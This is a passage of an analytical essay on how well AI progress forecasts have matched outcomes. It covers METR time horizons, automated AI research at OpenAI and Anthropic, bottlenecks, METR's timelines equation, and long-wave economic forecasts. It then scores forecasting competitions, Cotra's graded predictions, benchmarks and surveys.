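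Such a large revision shows that the forecasters take new evidence seriously, but it relies mainly on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by overall progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The speed-up of 1.7 is the central estimate, 2, raised to the power 0.8, and the same calculation turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4. At 1.2, the old model would hardly have needed correcting. Selecting rare futures from a model that has just forecast poorly is also risky, because they may match the observation for the wrong reasons.

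### Computing power and automated research as causes

Kleinknecht and other long-wave theorists looked for a cause that would let them predict the next turning point, but found none with a steady lag. AI forecasters have two causes that can be observed in operation.

Growth in computing power helps explain why AI improves exponentially. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth doesn't explain why AI's doubling times should get shorter, which would require the supply of computing power to grow at a rising rate. If growth in the supply slows, the doubling times will lengthen unless something else makes up for it.

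The other cause is AI doing AI research, where better models speed up the work that produces better models. Davidson made a similar argument about world output. AI companies now publish figures on AI's role in AI research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of coding agents with the working time of people. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. Running time measures effort, so a failed three-hour attempt counts as much as a successful one.

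OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unaided, in October, up from 23% in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and about 25% for writing the complex code that runs finished models. These percentages depend on which tasks researchers hand over. The trend understates progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if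 they learn to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

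METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is a better guide to the date than the 45-fold rise in code, which produced a much smaller rise in progress. A doubling would still be the strongest evidence yet that the loop has begun to work.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

Bottlenecks, the steps that AI can't speed up, can weaken the loop. If AI instantly does half of the work in a project, the project takes half as long, and even if AI does 90% of it, the project can only go ten times as fast. OpenAI concedes that research progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use, because the hardest tasks to automate and the supply of computing power will hold research back. High-level planning accounted for only a tiny share of its agents' output.

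Human review is another bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents increased the volume of code but not the amount of finished software, because the work of checking the code cancelled out the gains. The study covers software in general, and AI companies may review their research code less strictly.

The other limit is diminishing returns, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas that also mattered in Roodman's calculations. Both limits appear in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its central equation is

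d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*),

where *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do and *C* is computing power. As *f* rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so halving those tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponent *α* sets how much extra labour helps, and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

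METR puts *α* between about 0.1 and 0.35, and *β* between 0.3 and 1. If *α* is 0.2, doubling the research staff speeds up progress by only 15%, because the extra people share the same computers. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same research effort improves it half as fast as before if *β* is 0.3, and a tenth as fast if *β* is 1.

The equation can be used to check November's figures. For AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast through labour alone, it would have to multiply the research staff by 4.5 if *α* is 0.35 and by 14 if *α* is 0.2. AI would then have to do between 78% and 93% of research tasks, far more than the 26% that Anthropic estimates Claude leads. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. For January 2026, METR's model put the automated share at 25% to 50%, while Anthropic estimates that Claude led almost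 none of the work. Still, the gap is large. Either extra labour helps more than METR assumed, or AI speeds up research in ways the equation leaves out, or AI caused less of the recent acceleration than METR thinks.

Lifland and his colleagues make the related point in their November update that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

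METR's equation gives a median date of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research, even though it assumes that the horizon's doubling time does not shrink and that AI never takes over the last few tasks. The note predicts that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. It describes the model's parameter values as educated guesses, and METR could not usefully test the model on data from before 2026 because AI did too little research then.

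### Which inputs are measured and which are judged

Forecasters can only measure inputs that describe the present, but most of the uncertainty about the date comes from inputs that describe the future. The table shows how much the date changes with each input. The first three rows use steady exponential growth, the fourth uses the AI Futures Model, and the last three use METR's simpler model.

| Input | Basis | Effect on the date |
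|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | measured, with a wide margin | 15 months between the ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, at four months a doubling |
| Doubling time of the horizon | measured | 30 months between doubling times of four and seven months, over ten doublings |
| Target horizon | judged | 28 months between Jurkovic's target and Lifland's, at 4.5 months a doubling |
| Shrinkage of the doublings | judged | automated coder in 2028 or in 2049 |
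| Growth in computing power | measured up to now, judged afterwards | modest |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas (*β*) | judged | still 2034 with *β* at 0.9 |
| Efficiency gain needed to raise automation from 50% to 73% | judged | after 2036 only if the gain exceeds 37-fold, unless *β* is also high |

The shrinkage moves the date by 21 years, and the data constrain it less than any other input. METR therefore left it out and instead assumed that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. This makes the date less sensitive to a single guess, but METR still lists the measurement of software progress as one of the note's two main uncertainties.

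AI's abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues warned in November. If that continues, forecasters will have to rely more on surveys and company reports.

Forecasters adjust the simulation's results by judgement. In August Halstead cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and Lifland lengthened his timelines to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Lifland had done the same in 2025, when the AI 2027 model gave December 2028 and he published 2030. Since August the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or a new law would delay the milestones without showing that the model was wrong.

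## Forecasts compared with outcomes

Fitting a curve to past data does not test it, however carefully a forecaster chose its inputs. The test is whether its forecasts match what happened once their dates have passed. Long-wave economists have made a few forecasts that can now be checked this way, and AI forecasters have made many in the past two years.

### Long-wave predictions since the 1980s

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht declined to make the mechanical forecast that an upswing would start between the late 1980s and the middle 1990s. That forecast can now be checked against growth figures. Korotayev and Tsirel later calculated the average growth of world output in each phase of the wave, using two sets of dates.

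| Phase | First dating | Growth per year | Second dating | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upswing | 1895–1913 | 2.57% | 1895–1929 | 2.34% |
| Downswing | 1914–1946 | 1.50% | 1930–1946 | 0.98% |
| Upswing | 1947–1973 | 4.84% | 1947–1973 | 4.84% |
| Downswing | 1974–1991 | 3.05% | 1974–1983 | 2.88% |
| Upswing | 1992–2007 | 3.49% | 1984–2007 | 3.42% |

Growth sped up, so the mechanical forecast got the direction right. But the increase was only about half a percentage point, compared with 0.9 and 3.3 points at the two earlier upturns in the first dating. A forecaster who expected a repeat of the 1947–1973 boom would have been wrong by more than 1.3 points. A forecaster who ignored long waves and assumed that growth would continue at its 1974–1991 rate would have been wrong by 0.4 points. The timing is hard to score because the upswing began in 1984 or 1992, depending on the dating.

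The most successful long-wave prediction was that the upswing would end and a downswing would begin around 2008–2010. Korotayev and Tsirel credit it to two works published in 2004 and 2006, before the financial crisis. World output growth did slow, from about 4.5% a year in 2000–2007 to about 3.7% a year in 2010–2019, by the International Monetary Fund's figures. But long-wave authors had offered many dates. Counting fifty years from the last peak gives anything from 2001 to 2030, depending on the chronology, so someone was likely to come close to 2008.

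Writing just after the crisis, Korotayev and Tsirel offered two readings of it. In the first, it marked the start of the downswing. They noted that it was unusually deep, like the slumps of 1929–1933 and 1973–1974, which lie on the borders between phases. By their reckoning it came three to five years early, which they blamed largely on mistakes by politicians, above all the George W. Bush administration.

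The second reading came from extending their fitted curve. In it, the crisis was a dip between two peaks of one upswing. Fast growth would resume in 2011–2012 and reach its maximum in 2018–2020, perhaps above the previous peak. They warned that small changes in the data shifted the part of the curve that produced this double peak, and said that nobody could yet decide between the readings.

The two published readings let the theory fit either a strong recovery or a weak one. The outcome favoured the pessimistic reading. Growth stayed between roughly 3% and 4% every year from 2012 to 2019, with no climb towards a peak, and was slowest in 2019. Output then shrank in the pandemic year of 2020. The optimistic reading had come from mechanical extrapolation, and the pessimistic one from a judgement about how bad the crisis looked. Korotayev and Tsirel had also said that the optimistic reading fitted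 better with a constant wave of about 52 years and the pessimistic one with shortening waves, so the result counts against the regular wave that their spectral test was meant to support.

Some authors had already named the industries of a sixth wave, chiefly nanotechnology and biotechnology, but its start date is uncertain. If the downswing that began in 2008 lasts 18 years, like the one of 1974–1991, the next upswing starts around 2026. If it lasts half of a 52-year wave, the upswing starts around 2034. If AI raises growth at any time in between, a supporter could claim it as the sixth wave, although those authors had named other technologies.

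### What forecasting competitions found about trends

Long waves provide too few forecasts to show which ways of extending a trend work, but forecasting competitions provide thousands. The Greek statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of these, the M competitions, since 1982. The organisers collect real time series, hold back the last stretch of each, and compare the errors in entrants' forecasts of that stretch.

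One of the steadiest findings concerns damped trends, which Gardner and McKenzie proposed in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). An ordinary trend method adds the same amount for every step ahead. A damped one shrinks the addition each time, so that the forecast *h* steps ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × trend,

where φ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose a series stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 a year. The undamped forecast for six years ahead is 160. With a φ of 0.9 it is 142, and however far ahead the forecaster looks, it never passes 190.

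The largest comparison was the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series. The standard undamped trend method had an average error of 13.8%, slightly worse than the 13.6% from repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment. The damped version, which assumes the trend will fade somewhat, had an error of 12.7%. Many trends do fade soon after a forecaster spots them, and damping reduces the error when that happens.

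The competitions tested this only up to six years ahead for annual series, two years for quarterly series and 18 months for monthly ones. Half a long wave takes 20 to 30 years, so they provide almost no evidence about forecasts that long. They do cover the time between one AI model and the next, but not the time it would take to reach a horizon of 125 years.

The results are also averages over ordinary business, financial, economic and population series, few of which grow several-fold in a year. These averages are a good starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a series. Damping would greatly change the AI example from the last section. A horizon of one week must double ten times to reach 1,024 weeks. If the first four months bring 0.9 of a doubling and each later four-month period brings 10% less than the one before, the total never exceeds nine doublings, and the horizon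 levels off at 512 weeks.

### METR's trend after March 2025

METR's trend has now been tested for nearly two years. When METR published the trend in March 2025, the best model it had measured was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, with a time horizon of about an hour. The table projects time horizons from one hour in February 2025, using both METR's seven-month doubling time and the faster pace it had tentatively suggested, taken here as a doubling every four months.

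| Model | Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.6 hours | 27 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month trend was too slow at every step. It implied a time horizon of one 40-hour week in early 2028, but the models METR measured got there about a year and a half sooner. The faster trend was much closer but still too slow in 2026. The last figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, which used longer tasks than the earlier measurements.

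Damping the trend would have made the error worse. A forecast that reduced the seven-month trend's monthly growth by 2% each month would have given 4.7 hours for September 2026, about an eighth of the measured value. Damping works best on average across 100,000 series, but it failed on this one because growth sped up instead of slowing.

The outcomes are less firm than the table suggests because METR changed its tasks while the forecasts were being tested. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, while the long-run estimate stayed at 196 days. METR also doesn't test every model. In the summer of 2026 it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the best measured model may not be the best one in use.

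*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on METR's January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by METR's November update, which gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The forecast still has a year to run.

### One forecaster's record

Cotra has published dated predictions and then graded them, which few forecasters do. In December 2024 Cotra answered a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 scored the answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Nearly every benchmark had improved less than Cotra predicted. The exception was the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the top score rose from 2% to 24% about a week after Cotra made the prediction.

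Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecast. Cotra expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of about $17 billion a year by December 2025, and the survey's organisers put it at $30.5 billion. The organisers' starting figure for 2024, which a friend of Cotra's thought was too low, may explain part of the miss. Cotra remarked that this reversed the usual view that people underrate progress on benchmarks and overrate usefulness.

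Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of it being below 15 hours or above about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because the recent pace might be faster. Within seven weeks of the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

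METR's November figure of about a working week lies between the two forecasts. It is 1.7 times the January forecast, at the edge of Cotra's original range, and well under half of the March one. Models released since then may have longer horizons, and Cotra was guessing at a figure that could not be measured with the tasks available at the time. On the evidence so far, however, the January forecast was closer than the March correction, which had raised the estimate fourfold because of a single result with a very wide margin of error.

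Cotra's January list also had ten concrete tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five fields. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would do each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives the scores for August.

| Field | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
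| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | not done |
| Logistics | a child's birthday party | unclear | a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | a coherent four-minute story | close | a festival-style short film | not done |
| Designing games | a two-hour visual novel | probably done | a very good ten-hour text game | not done |
| Mathematics | the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | done | a paper fit for a top journal | done in spirit |

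Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics and video about on time. But Cotra graded the tasks with help from two of the AI models concerned, and chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Whether the journal paper counts depends on whether the AI must also explain its proof well enough to publish it. The wedding is the clearest failure, which Cotra attributes to weak reliability and judgement over a long real-world project.

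One revenue forecast looks likely to be met or even exceeded. Cotra expected the three companies' combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $110 billion in December 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year.

### Two benchmarks that started near zero

Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, was meant to remain difficult for a long time. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

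The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This result is harder to dismiss than a mathematics score because clients had paid for the projects.

Low scores of this kind are a poor basis for scepticism. Scores that run from 0 to 100% tend to follow an S-curve, which hardly rises at first. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) show early progress better. On the Remote Labor Index they rose from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a 27-fold increase, or one doubling every 2.75 months. In October 2025, a reader who saw only the 2.5% score could not tell whether 40% was one year away or ten. The same reader now cannot extrapolate Tier 4 scores at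 all, because that test is saturated.

### Surveys and tournaments

Groups of forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and by a wider margin than extrapolations of METR's long-run trend did. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

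In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record on political and economic questions. Participants estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put it at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One outcome doesn't show that either estimate was wrong, but the superforecasters were further off despite their better general record.

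Survey forecasts of distant dates can't be checked against outcomes yet, but we can see how much they change. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. A thirteen-year shift in one year suggests that the forecasts had no firm basis.

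If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Revisions to the end dates of hyperbolic curves were predictable, because the dates moved later nearly every time the data were extended. AI timelines have moved in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that forecasts shortened in late 2024 and early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then lengthened past their starting point in the second half of 2025. In 2026 many forecasters shortened them again.

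An older forecast by Cotra shows where such an error can come from. In 2020 Cotra estimated the date of transformative AI from the computing power it might need, and Davidson later made a similar forecast. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, found that both were close on spending and the price of computing. But they badly underestimated improvement in algorithms, which was about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 243-fold at the actual rate and less than fourfold at the assumed one.

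Cotra had taken the 30% mainly from one study of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Matching an old model is an easy task with few improvements left to find, and progress at the frontier was much faster. Kondratieff made a comparable choice when he used prices as a proxy for output.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Many forecasts have predicted faster AI progress than occurred, and company leaders made some of the worst. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) cites Elon Musk's prediction that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of all software code by the end of the year. None of this happened on time. Claude was writing more than 90%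 of the code at Anthropic by September 2026, but that was nine months late and at only one company, which sells Claude.

Independent researchers also overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. The best model at that time had a horizon of a little over two hours, and models reached eight hours about half a year later.

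*AI 2027* made the most detailed set of predictions, and its forecasters graded the part about 2025 early in 2026. They found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the forecasters preferred to weight by category. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027.

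By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues had reversed their view and calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier 65% grade averages several kinds of progress in 2025, while the new one uses a single quantity, which METR estimates with a wide margin of error. But anyone who had treated the 65% as settled and delayed every later date in proportion would now be far off.

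The most serious current claim that forecasts overshoot comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (9 minutes). Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

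Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of task. METR's horizon wasn't meant to describe a researcher's ordinary day, much of which has no clear test of success. Staff also give the models some tasks that no one could complete. Naam lists this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of both companies. The comparison is strong evidence that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a model can do a week of real work. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress, because it covers only four months, and OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

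### Doubt in both directions

The errors in this record go in both directions, and one forecaster can make both kinds within a year. Uncertainty about a curve is therefore not a reason to expect later dates. If ten doublings remain and each takes four months, the target is 40 months away. If the doubling time could be one and a half times longer or shorter, the range is 27 to 60 months. The range extends further on the late side, but the uncertainty also makes the earliest plausible date more than a year sooner.

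Sceptics often point out, correctly, that the exponential may bend, but then plan only for a downward bend. Ge and colleagues fitted such a bend, and a new model soon passed the ceiling of their curve. Forecasters who doubted that an AI would soon win olympiad gold or solve the hardest tier of FrontierMath were also surprised by how early these results came.

Most of these surprises follow from one development, the training of reasoning models since 2024, which raised mathematics and programming scores together, so they are not independent. A sceptic who was wrong about all of them therefore made one error rather than several, and a believer whose fast forecasts came true in 2026 was likewise right about one thing.

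More forecasts can be checked in 2027. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged about 6% likely. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for the same year.
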